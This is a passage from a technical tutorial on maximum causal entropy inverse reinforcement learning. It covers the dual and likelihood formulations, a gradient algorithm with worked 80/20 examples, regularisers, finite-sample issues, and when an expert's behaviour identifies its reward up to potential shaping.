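Let $g(\theta) = \max_\pi \Lambda(\pi,\theta)$, where π no longer has to satisfy the constraint. The second term of Λ is zero for any policy that satisfies the constraint, so $g(\theta)$ is at least as large as the entropy we are trying to find, for every θ. The dual problem is to find the θ that minimizes this upper bound.

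Now define $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The expected discounted value of this function under π is $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so

$$-g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_\theta] - \max_\pi\big(H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta]\big).$$

This is the score in the IRL operator, restricted to rewards that are linear in the features. Minimising $g$ therefore finds the best linear reward, and the multipliers are its weights. Gleave and Toyer say only that we are "(somewhat) justified" in reading the multipliers as reward weights, because the resulting policy solves equations very similar to those of an ordinary planning problem. Their caution seems right, since the derivation shows that rewarding the features can reproduce the expert's feature totals, but not that the expert wanted those features.

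At the solution, each weight $\theta_i$ is also the rate at which the policy's entropy falls per extra unit of feature $i$. In the 80/20 example, the only feature is whether the expert took the first action. The entropy of a choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ changes at the rate $\log((1-p)/p)$ as $p$ rises, which is $-\log 4$ at $p = 0.8$. So the weight is $\log 4$, or 1.386, as in the table.

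This works only if the lowest upper bound equals the maximum entropy, a property called strong duality. According to Ziebart and colleagues, strong duality holds if some policy can achieve the feature totals and the fitted distribution gives every action some probability. An expert who always takes the first action breaks the second condition. No finite $r_1$ makes a soft-optimal agent choose that action every time, so the score keeps improving as $r_1$ grows and never reaches a maximum.

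### Convex in occupancy measures, but not in policies

Strong duality normally relies on convexity, and whether the constrained problem is convex depends on the variables used. Ziebart and colleagues are right to call it convex in their variables, and Gleave and Toyer are right that it is not convex in general in theirs.

The set of policies that match the expert can be non-convex, a situation Gleave and Toyer describe. For example, suppose a person has to go through two doors. They go through the first with probability $p$ and, if they reach the second, go through it with probability $q$. Ignoring discounting, suppose the feature constraint is that they get through both doors half the time, so $pq = 0.5$. The policies $(p, q) = (1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ both satisfy this constraint, but their average, $(0.75, 0.75)$, does not, because it gets the person through both doors 56% of the time.

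Averaging the occupancy measures instead avoids this problem. The averaged person is at the second door 75% of the time and goes through it 50% of the time, which gives the policy (0.75, 0.67), and $0.75 \times 0.67 = 0.5$. Feature totals are linear in the occupancy measure, so averaging two matching occupancy measures always gives another match. Ziebart and colleagues get the same benefit by working with the probabilities of whole action sequences, where the product $pq$ is a single variable.

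Ho and Ermon prove what we need about the entropy. Write $D(s)$ for the discounted time spent in state $s$, which is the sum of $\rho(s,a)$ over the actions. In terms of occupancy measures, the entropy is

$$\bar H(\rho) = \sum_{s} D(s)\log D(s) - \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\log\rho(s,a),$$

and this function is strictly concave: the average of two different occupancy measures has more entropy than the average of their entropies. The valid occupancy measures form a convex set, because the flow-balance conditions are linear. We are therefore maximising a strictly concave function over a convex set, which has no false peaks and at most one solution. Since each occupancy measure belongs to one policy, we can solve the problem in occupancy measures and then convert the answer.

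### The same problem as maximum likelihood

Another natural way to score a reward is by how probable it makes the expert's recorded actions, and this gives the same score.

The soft-optimal policy for $r$, which we can write as $\pi_r$, satisfies

$$\log\pi_r(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a] - V(s).$$

Now add this up along the expert's trajectories, multiplying step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and take the expectation. The value of the next state at each step cancels with the value of the current state one step later. Only the value of the initial state is left, and its expectation is the best achievable total of reward and entropy. So

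$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log\pi_r(a\mid s)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r(s,a)] - \max_\pi\big(H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)]\big).$$

The left side is the expected log-likelihood of the expert's actions, with later actions discounted, and the right side is the IRL score. Gleave and Toyer note that, when $\gamma$ is below 1, the discounted likelihood raises the probability of the action at time $t$ to the power $\gamma^t$, so it is not a proper probability distribution over trajectories. It is better to think of it as a weighted measure of fit.

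The identity holds for any reward. Linear rewards add two things. The score becomes concave in θ, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum, and the gradient becomes very simple. When θ changes slightly, the best policy changes too, but at a maximum a small change of policy has no first-order effect on the total. Only the direct effect of θ on the reward counts, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta = \mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi_\theta),$$

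the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. If the expert collects more of a feature than the learner does, we raise its weight.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves the equivalence for linear rewards in discounted problems that never end. In the 80/20 example, the best log-likelihood is −0.50 and the maximum entropy is 0.50, so the two differ only in sign. The paper's theorem leaves out this sign difference.

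Economists had a closely related model, dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes maximum causal entropy IRL as "nearly isomorphic" to it under the usual assumptions of that field. In that model, people maximise exactly, but their rewards include random shocks that the observer can't see. With the right distribution of shocks, the choice probabilities are the same as the soft-optimal ones. So we can't tell from a good fit whether the expert made mistakes or had reasons that weren't recorded.

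### The algorithm, line by line

For a small MDP, we can follow the gradient directly. Heim gives the full procedure, which takes as input the MDP without its reward, the recorded trajectories, and the features of every state and action.

1. Compute the expert's feature totals $\hat\mu_E$ by averaging over the recordings. This needs doing only once.
2. Choose starting weights θ, for example all zeros.
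3. Run soft value iteration with the reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ to get the learner's policy $\pi_\theta$.
4. Compute how much discounted time $D(s)$ the learner spends in each state. Start from $D = 0$ and repeat the update $D(s) \leftarrow \eta(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a} D(s')\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s')\,T(s\mid s',a)$ until it settles.
5. Add up the learner's feature totals, $\mu(\pi_\theta) = \sum_{s,a} D(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a)$.
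6. Update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\hat\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta))$, where α is the step size.
7. Go back to line 3, and stop when the difference in line 6 is close to zero.

Line 4 here includes the discount, while Heim's version omits it and relies on the process reaching a terminal state. Heim also shrinks the step size over time by dividing it by a counter that starts at a value such as 1,000. The guide divides the expert's features by the length of each recording but uses totals for the learner. The subtraction in line 6 only makes sense if both are on the same scale.

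We now apply the algorithm to the 80/20 example, which has a single decision. The learner takes the first action with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the gradient is 0.8 minus that probability. We start from a reward difference of $\theta = 0$ and use a step size of 1.

| Step | Reward difference θ | Learner's policy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50/50 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 57/43 | 0.226 |
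| 2 | 0.526 | 63/37 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 0.933 | 72/28 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 77/23 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 1.357 | 79.5/20.5 | 0.005 |
| Limit | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 80/20 | 0 |

The steps get smaller as the learner approaches the expert. If the expert instead repeats the choice forever with γ = 0.9, the feature totals are ten times as large. The first gradient is then 3, and a step of size 1 overshoots to a policy of 95/5. The solution is still $\ln 4$, but a sensible step size depends on the discount.

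The planning problem in line 3 takes the most computation. It is quick to solve on a small grid but impractical when the states are camera images or a robot's joint angles, because lines 3 to 5 go through every state and action.

### What policy do we end up with?

Suppose we run IRL to get a reward and then compute the soft-optimal policy for it. Ho and Ermon showed that we can describe this policy without mentioning the reward. Write $\mathrm{RL}(r)$ for the soft-optimal policy under $r$. Their Proposition 3.2, in terms of rewards, is

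$$\mathrm{RL}\big(\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)\big) = \arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*\big(\rho_{\pi_E} - \rho_\pi\big).$$

Here $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of ψ:

$$\psi^*(x) = \sup_r\Big(\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) - \psi(r)\Big).$$

When $x = \rho_{\pi_E} - \rho_\pi$, the sum is the expert's expected return under $r$ minus the learner's. The conjugate is the largest value, over all rewards, of this difference minus the penalty on the reward. If it is small, no reward with a small penalty gives the expert a much higher return than the learner. The proposition therefore describes a learner that stays as random as possible while keeping its occupancy measure close to the expert's, where ψ determines how closeness is measured.

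Ho and Ermon work with costs, so their version contains $\psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E})$. Song and colleagues keep the same order of subtraction although they use rewards. The order makes no difference if $\psi$ treats $r$ and $-r$ alike, but it matters for a regulariser that allows only positive rewards.

The proof treats IRL as a game between a learner, who chooses an occupancy measure ρ, and an opponent, who chooses a reward. Define

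$$L(\rho,r) = -\bar H(\rho) - \psi(r) + \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a).$$

The learner wants $L$ to be small and the opponent wants it to be large.

1. For a fixed reward, $L$ is strictly convex in ρ. For a fixed ρ, it is concave in $r$. The set of valid occupancy measures is convex and compact, so the minimax theorem applies and it does not matter who moves first.
2. If the opponent moves first, their best choice is a reward $\tilde r$ that solves the IRL problem. If the learner moves first, their best choice is the occupancy measure $\rho_A$ that minimises $-\bar H(\rho) + \psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho)$.
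3. Because the two orders give the same value, $(\rho_A, \tilde r)$ is a saddle point, where neither player can do better by changing their choice alone. In particular, $\rho_A$ minimises $L(\rho,\tilde r)$.
4. The occupancy measure of $\mathrm{RL}(\tilde r)$ also minimises $L(\rho,\tilde r)$, by the definition of a soft-optimal policy. Strict convexity allows only one minimiser, so the two are the same, and so are their policies.

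The argument assumes that a best reward exists. For the expert who always takes the first action, this assumption holds only if ψ keeps the reward finite.

We can check the proposition on the 80/20 expert by adding the penalty $\psi = 0.05\,r_1^2$, still with $r_2 = 0$. For the reward route, we set the gradient $0.8 - \pi(a_1) - 0.1\,r_1$ to zero and get $r_1 = 0.90$, which gives a policy of about 71/29. For the direct route, the conjugate of $\psi$ is $5x^2$, so we minimise $-H(\pi) + 5\,(0.8-\pi(a_1))^2$ and get the same policy. The penalty makes the learner's policy closer to an even choice than the expert's.

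### What the regulariser does

The choice of ψ leads to quite different methods.

| Regulariser ψ | Penalty $\psi^*$ on a mismatch | Resulting learner |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every reward | 0 if the occupancy measures are equal, otherwise infinite | Copies the expert's occupancy measure exactly |
| Zero for rewards $w\cdot\phi$, otherwise infinite | 0 if the feature totals are equal, otherwise infinite | Solves the original feature-matching problem |
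| As above, but with weights $w$ of length at most 1 | Distance between the two lists of feature totals | Trades closeness of features against entropy |
| $\tfrac{c}{2}$ times the sum of squared rewards | Sum of squared differences in occupancy, divided by $2c$ | Trades closeness of occupancy against entropy |

Any constant ψ has the same effect as ψ = 0. With such a ψ, if the expert gives every action positive probability, one solution is the reward $r(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this reward makes every soft value $V(s)$ equal to zero and has $\pi_E$ as its soft-optimal policy. For the 80/20 expert, the reward is −0.22 for the first action and −1.61 for the second, and the difference is again 1.386. They call this reward "myopic" because an agent with it has no reason to look ahead.

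This solution is somewhat deflating because it just rewrites the policy as a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that IRL over rewards of this form is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which fits the policy directly by maximum likelihood. IRL can therefore improve on cloning only if we restrict or penalise the rewards in a way that reflects something true about the task. They suggest IRL when a simple reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning when the reverse holds.

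Restricting the rewards has its own risk. Ho and Ermon show that if no reward in the class explains the expert, a learner can do at least as well as the expert on every reward in the class and still behave differently. In experiments on simulated robots, they compared two methods that use linear reward classes. On the Ant robot, both methods produced policies that did consistently worse than choosing actions at random.

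Several rewards often explain the expert equally well, and the regulariser ψ then determines which one is selected. *IQ-Learn* (2021) notes that a strongly convex ψ leaves exactly one solution. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which uses the same objective, gives identifiability as one purpose of the regulariser. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) rejects that reading in its discussion of IQ-Learn and calls the selection a penalty preference. The lecture note is right. A small quadratic penalty selects rewards of 0.69 and −0.69 over rewards of 1.39 and 0, but both pairs explain the 80/20 expert's behaviour equally well.

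We can defend the choice in Bayesian terms. If we treat $e^{-\psi(r)}$ as a prior probability, up to a scale factor that depends on the amount of data, then IRL finds the most probable reward given the recordings, and the quality of that selection depends on the prior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports, for example, that the heuristic Ng and Russell used in 2000 corresponds to a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

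### What goes wrong with a finite set of recordings

So far we have assumed that we know the expert's policy, or at least the exact feature totals. Recordings of the expert give us only estimates, which causes several problems.

The simplest problem is that a reward can become infinite. If the 80/20 expert makes ten choices, there is an 11% chance that all ten are the first action. If they are, the gradient is always positive and $r_1$ grows without limit. The penalty $0.05\,r_1^2$ stops it at about 1.6, which gives a policy of 84/16. Ziebart and colleagues suggest letting the feature totals differ from the recorded ones by a small amount, which also leads to a penalty on the weights. If that amount were 0.1, the learner would take the first action 90% of the time and $r_1$ would be $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

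Exact matching fails for a similar reason. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, so their estimated occupancy is zero. Ho and Ermon point out that a learner that matches these estimates exactly must never visit those pairs, only because they weren't recorded. They therefore consider constant ψ useful for theory but not for practice.

The gap objective and the likelihood can disagree on finite data when transitions are random. This is because the likelihood argument replaced the expected value of the next state with the value of the state the expert actually reached. These are equal on average, but can differ by chance in any one recording. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two objectives still agree on finite data if transitions are deterministic.

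Their example has two rooms, $x$ and $y$, and two rounds. The agent starts in $x$. In the first round, action $a$ always leads to $y$, while action $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. In the second round, action $a$ earns $\theta_x$ in room $x$ and $\theta_y$ in room $y$, and everything else earns nothing. In the only recording, the expert chose $b$, landed in $y$ and chose $a$.

| $(\theta_x, \theta_y)$ | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
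|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 |
| (−1, 3), halfway between | 1.64 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 |

The reward halfway between the two fits worse than either, so the likelihood is not concave, and a gradient-based algorithm can get stuck. The gap objective is concave in the reward for any data.

The gap objective is still not the better estimate here, as we can see by extending the paper's example to what each method infers about the expert. The gap objective fits the recorded features, which show the expert earning $\theta_y$ every time. The only way to match them is to go to $y$ for certain, so the fitted learner starts with action $a$, which the expert did not choose. The likelihood accounts for the expert's decision to gamble when $y$ was available for certain, and it favours rewards that make $x$ more attractive. With only one recording, the gap objective treats an unlucky outcome as something the expert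 wanted, but with enough recordings luck averages out and the two methods agree.

This kind of difficulty also arises outside constructed examples. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) reports that an undiscounted likelihood is not concave on an existing data set. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both as accurate as the data allow and fast enough to run when transitions are random, even for small MDPs.

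For linear rewards, they prove that the squared error in the weights estimated with the gap objective shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories and the error is weighted most heavily in the directions that most affect behaviour. Earlier error bounds on the performance of IRL shrank only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For the 80/20 expert, the usual large-sample formula gives the estimated reward difference a standard error of about 0.25 after 100 choices and 0.025 after 10,000. The result holds even if the expert is not exactly soft-optimal, but the estimate then approaches the best reward in the class, which may still describe the expert poorly.

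More data may not help if the demonstrators differ in skill. A common approach assumes that they all have the same reward and gives each one an entropy weight based on their assumed skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a data set with good and bad demonstrators where the truly optimal behaviour is clearly suboptimal under every reward fitted this way. The paper's method, which keeps every reward compatible with the stated skill levels, has a small error bound on the same data. The construction is a worst case in which the entropy weights are fixed before the reward is fitted.

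### Rewards that are not linear

Linear rewards require someone to choose the right features. Researchers often use a neural network instead, whose parameters θ determine the reward in a complicated way. The likelihood still makes sense, and Zeng and colleagues show that its gradient has almost the same form:

$$\nabla_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a)\big].$$

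In the algorithm, line 3 uses the new reward, and the derivatives of that reward replace the fixed features in lines 1, 5 and 6. These derivatives change with θ, so we must repeat line 1 after every update. Gleave and Toyer note that the derivation from feature matching no longer applies, but that the method does seem to work well in practice. The score is still concave in the reward, but not necessarily in the parameters, which the algorithm adjusts.

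A small change to the 80/20 example can make the algorithm fail. Suppose we write the reward difference as $w^2$ and adjust $w$. The gradient is then $2w$ times the difference between 0.8 and the learner's probability. If we start at $w = 0$, the gradient is zero and the algorithm stops immediately with a 50/50 policy, although $w \approx 1.18$ would reproduce the 80/20 split.

Zeng and colleagues guarantee only that their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero. Such a point is the best reward when rewards are linear, but otherwise it may not be, as with $w = 0$. Their algorithm reduces the computation in line 3 because it improves the policy by one step between updates of the reward instead of solving the planning problem completely. It takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ to bring the expected squared length of the gradient below ε.

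Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, prove a stronger result for two-layer neural networks. If the network is wide enough, their algorithm gets within ε of the best possible reward. The number of steps in the guarantee is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving ε multiplies it by 256. The proof relies on very wide networks behaving almost like linear functions near their starting point, and the algorithm trains only the first layer. The result therefore gives limited reassurance about the deeper networks that people use in practice.

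## Which rewards a single expert's behaviour can tell apart

Suppose we have unlimited recordings, so we know the expert's policy exactly, and we use no regulariser ψ to favour some rewards over others. The IRL operator then returns every reward that makes this policy soft-optimal. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly which rewards these are.

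### One reward for every choice of values

Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with soft value $V(s) = v(s)$ in every state:

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a].$$

No other reward makes $\pi$ soft-optimal with value function $v$, because every soft-optimal policy satisfies $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a] - V(s)$. Setting $V = v$ and rearranging gives $r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]$.

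We also have to check that this reward works. If we compute action values from $v$, the terms in $v(s')$ cancel and leave $Q(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$. One update of soft value iteration then gives

$$\beta\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big) = v(s) + \beta\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = v(s),$$

since the probabilities add up to 1. The update leaves $v$ unchanged. Only one function has this property, because each update brings any two guesses closer together, so $v$ is the soft value. The soft-optimal policy is $\exp((Q-v)/\beta)$, which is π.

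The 80/20 expert from earlier faces the same choice forever, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. There is only one state, so $v$ is a single number and the formula becomes $r = \log\pi + 0.1\,v$. Setting $v = 0$ gives the myopic reward, about (−0.22, −1.61). Setting $v = 10$ adds 1 to both entries, giving (0.78, −0.61). The two entries differ by 1.386 for any $v$, so the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant.

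With more states, the policy leaves more numbers in the reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, the values $v(s)$, one for each state.

### The freedom is potential shaping

If two rewards fit the same policy, with soft values $v$ and $v + \Phi$, they differ by

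$$F(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a].$$

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 for ordinary reinforcement learning. They used the opposite sign, which makes no difference because Φ can be any function of the state. If we add up $F$ along a trajectory with the usual discount, the terms cancel as they did in the likelihood argument, leaving only $\Phi(s_0)$ on average. The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy gains the same amount.

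Shaping also leaves ordinary optimal policies unchanged, but so do many other changes to the reward. For example, half of all possible rewards make always steering optimal for the captain. Under the entropy model, if we know the environment, β and γ, shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the policy the same.

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two results into a single theorem that a change to the reward preserves the soft-optimal policy if and only if it is potential shaping. They also allow the reward to depend on the next state, and for such rewards the "only if" is slightly too strong. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, we can add 1 to the reward for one outcome and subtract 1 from the reward for the other without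 changing the policy, but this is not potential shaping in general. The theorem is correct for the expected reward $r(s,a)$.

### Why the ambiguity matters

Suppose the expert starts in a state with two actions. The first leads to end state A and the second to end state B. The only action in each end state is to stay there. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the expert takes the first action 80% of the time.

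One explanation of the expert's behaviour is that the first action earns ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and everything else earns nothing. Another is that the actions earn nothing, but each step in the first end state, A, earns 0.154. These rewards are worth 1.54 on arrival in A and 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.386 at the moment of choice. The two reward functions differ by shaping, with Φ = 1.54 in A and 0 elsewhere, so no recording of this expert can tell them apart.

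Now swap where the actions lead, so that the first goes to B and the second to A.

| Worth of the first action | Worth of end state A | First action, original layout | First action, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.693 | 0.693 | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.386 | 80% | 20% |
| −1.386 | 2.773 | 80% | 1.5% |

If the first action is worth $x$, then A must be worth $\ln 4 - x$, and the log odds of the first action after the swap are $2x - \ln 4$, which can be any number. So even if we know exactly how the expert behaves in the original layout, we can't rule out any prediction for the new one unless we also know something about the reward.

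How far an expert's behaviour narrows down the possible rewards depends on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same features in different layouts, where the second grid leaves a strictly larger set of rewards possible. A reward taught in the first grid works in both, but one taught only in the second can fail in the first.

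### Observing the same reward in two environments

Suppose we observe two experts with the same reward and the same β. The first has discount factor γ and transitions $T$, and the second has $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde T$. We can write the formula for the reward once for each expert and subtract. The unknown reward drops out:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)} = \big(\tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde v(s')\mid s,a]\big) - \big(v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]\big).$$

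We know the left side. On the right are two unknown values for each state, and there is one linear equation for each state and action. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the best we can hope for is to find the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')\mid s,a] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')\mid s,a] \quad\text{for all } s, a$$

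forces at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ to be constant. They prove that the reward that fits both policies, if there is one, is then unique up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Let $T_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$ and $I$ the identity matrix. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

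$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T_{a_1} & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde T_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma T_{a_k} & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde T_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The two-state ship passes this test when only the discount factor varies. Suppose two captains have β = 1 and the same unknown rewards. The first has γ = 0.5 and steers 51.8% of the time. The second has γ = 0.9 and steers 60.5% of the time. We set the reward for drifting to 0, which fixes the constant. Drifting leads back to sea, so $\log\pi(\text{drift}) = \gamma V_{\text{sea}} - V_{\text{sea}}$, and this gives $V_{\text{sea}}$ as 1.46 for the first captain and 9.30 for the second. Their probabilities of steering then give one equation each:

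$$r_{\text{steer}} + r_{\text{port}} = 0.8, \qquad r_{\text{steer}} + 9\,r_{\text{port}} = 8.8.$$

Either equation alone has infinitely many solutions, but together they give a reward of 1 for the port and −0.2 for steering, which are the values used to calculate the captains' behaviour.

The environments also need to differ enough. If the second captain's discount factor were 0.51, the 9 would become 1.04, and an error in either right-hand side could be multiplied by about 25 in the port's reward. Cao and colleagues warn about this. In their test on a random MDP with ten states and five actions, they used discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25. Fitting the first policy alone reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly from six starting points but got the reward wrong. Fitting both policies recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

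Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition under which two experts who differ only in their discount factors are enough: constants must be the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action. In the ship example, steering leads to port and drifting leads to sea, so such a function must have the same value in both. The paper's abstract could give the impression that any two discount factors are enough.

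The rank test also requires care when we only have estimates of the transitions, since a tiny error can raise a matrix's rank. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, Rolland and colleagues require the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix in the rank test to exceed $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma,\tilde\gamma)$.

### When full recovery is too much to ask

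The swapped end states fail the rank test because the matrix has rank 4 and the test requires 5. Observing both layouts tells us how much of the expert's preference is for the first action and how much is for A, but not the general level of reward in the starting state. The expert always leaves that state at once and never returns, so adding 1 to the reward for both starting actions doesn't change its behaviour. The level would matter only in a third environment where the expert could choose to wait at the start.

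Rolland and colleagues prove that in every MDP with an exogenous variable, some ambiguity about the reward remains however many experts we observe. An exogenous variable is one whose changes don't depend on the agent's actions, such as the weather. An expert may love sunny days, but no action makes sun more likely, so this preference never affects the expert's choices.

A more modest goal is to predict behaviour in a particular new environment. Every reward that fits two observed experts gives the right policy in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow the set of rewards further. Equivalently, adding the third environment to the matrix raises its rank by exactly $n$.

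Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. Once they had four experts with different wind distributions, adding more gave no further information about the reward. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it gave the correct policy under a new wind distribution. They also modelled a firm that chooses its investment while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states and two experts, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for full recovery, but the condition for predicting a third expert's behaviour held.

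### Restricting the reward

Often there is only one environment, and the ambiguity has to be removed by an assumption about the reward. One option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a reward of this kind fits the policy if and only if some function $v$ satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a_0\mid s)} = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a_0]\big) \quad\text{for all } s, a,$$

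where $a_0$ is any fixed action. If one exists, it is unique up to a constant under the same condition as for two discount factors. In a deterministic environment, the condition has a simple form. Call two states linked if a single state can lead to either of them, and extend the links through chains. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when every state is linked to every other.

The ship meets this condition, so one captain's behaviour is enough to give an answer, but the answer is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the data. If we assume that steering and drifting earn the same reward, the behaviour of the captain with γ = 0.5 implies that a step in port earns 0.8 more than a step at sea. In fact, it earns 1 more than drifting and 1.2 more than steering.

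Economists have a different solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* traces it to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and calls it the anchor-action assumption. If we know the reward of one action $a_0$ in every state, the formula gives

$$v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a_0] = r(s,a_0) - \beta\log\pi(a_0\mid s).$$

This gives one equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution because γ is below 1. That solution determines the other rewards, with no unknown constant. But the anchor rewards must be right. If we know that drifting earns 0 and the port earns 1, one captain's behaviour implies a reward of −0.2 for steering. If we instead set the port's reward to 0 for convenience, the same behaviour implies 0.8, and we wrongly conclude that the captain enjoys steering.

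A deadline can also help us tell rewards apart, provided that the reward stays the same at every step and we know what the final state is worth. Suppose a captain at sea has two decisions left and nothing to gain afterwards. At the last decision, the captain's odds of steering rather than drifting depend only on the immediate rewards, so we can infer from them how the reward for steering compares with the reward for drifting. We can then use the odds at the first decision to infer what the port is worth.

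Cao and colleagues give the general conditions. The expert must be able to be in any of the $n$ states just before the deadline, and there must be $n$ action sequences whose expected discounted visits to the states are linearly independent. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the expert can stay in the starting state, can reach every state within $d$ steps, and has at least $d+1$ decisions. If the reward may change over time, a deadline alone does not help. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for that case, which includes a free function of the state at each step, and uses assumptions about sparsity and rank to narrow the set of possible rewards.

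Restricting the reward to a few known features can greatly reduce ambiguity. For the investing firm, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and investment. The two experts' behaviour then determined all three weights exactly.

Picking one reward by a fixed rule adds no information about the expert. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to select a single reward from the set that fits the expert's behaviour, which they describe as only a representative of that set. Their guarantees concern how quickly an estimate approaches this representative, which may be far from the expert's own reward.

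### Continuous states and the speed of learning

Cao and colleagues prove their basic theorem for a finite number of states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to continuous quantities such as speed or steering angle. In their setting the process lasts $T$ steps without discounting, and the rewards are bounded and may change from step to step. Two rewards lead to the same distribution over trajectories if and only if their difference is

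$$\Phi_t(s) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a], \qquad \Phi_{T+1} = 0,$$

plus a change that affects only events of probability zero. Such events include visits to states that the process cannot reach from its starting distribution. In a continuous problem they can also include driving at exactly 50 km/h, so a bonus for that speed would have no effect. An event that merely happens to be missing from the recordings does not count. All soft-optimal policies in a given environment have the same events of probability zero, because they never rule out an action. If we also require the policies to agree in the unreachable states, shaping is the only freedom left.

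For linear rewards $\theta\cdot\phi$, the same theorem shows which weights we can learn. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives, with respect to $\theta$, of the best achievable total of reward and entropy. $H$ is zero in a direction exactly when moving the weights in that direction does not change behaviour. For example, suppose the first action has one feature and end state A has another. In the original layout, the first action and end state A always occur together, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount does not change behaviour.

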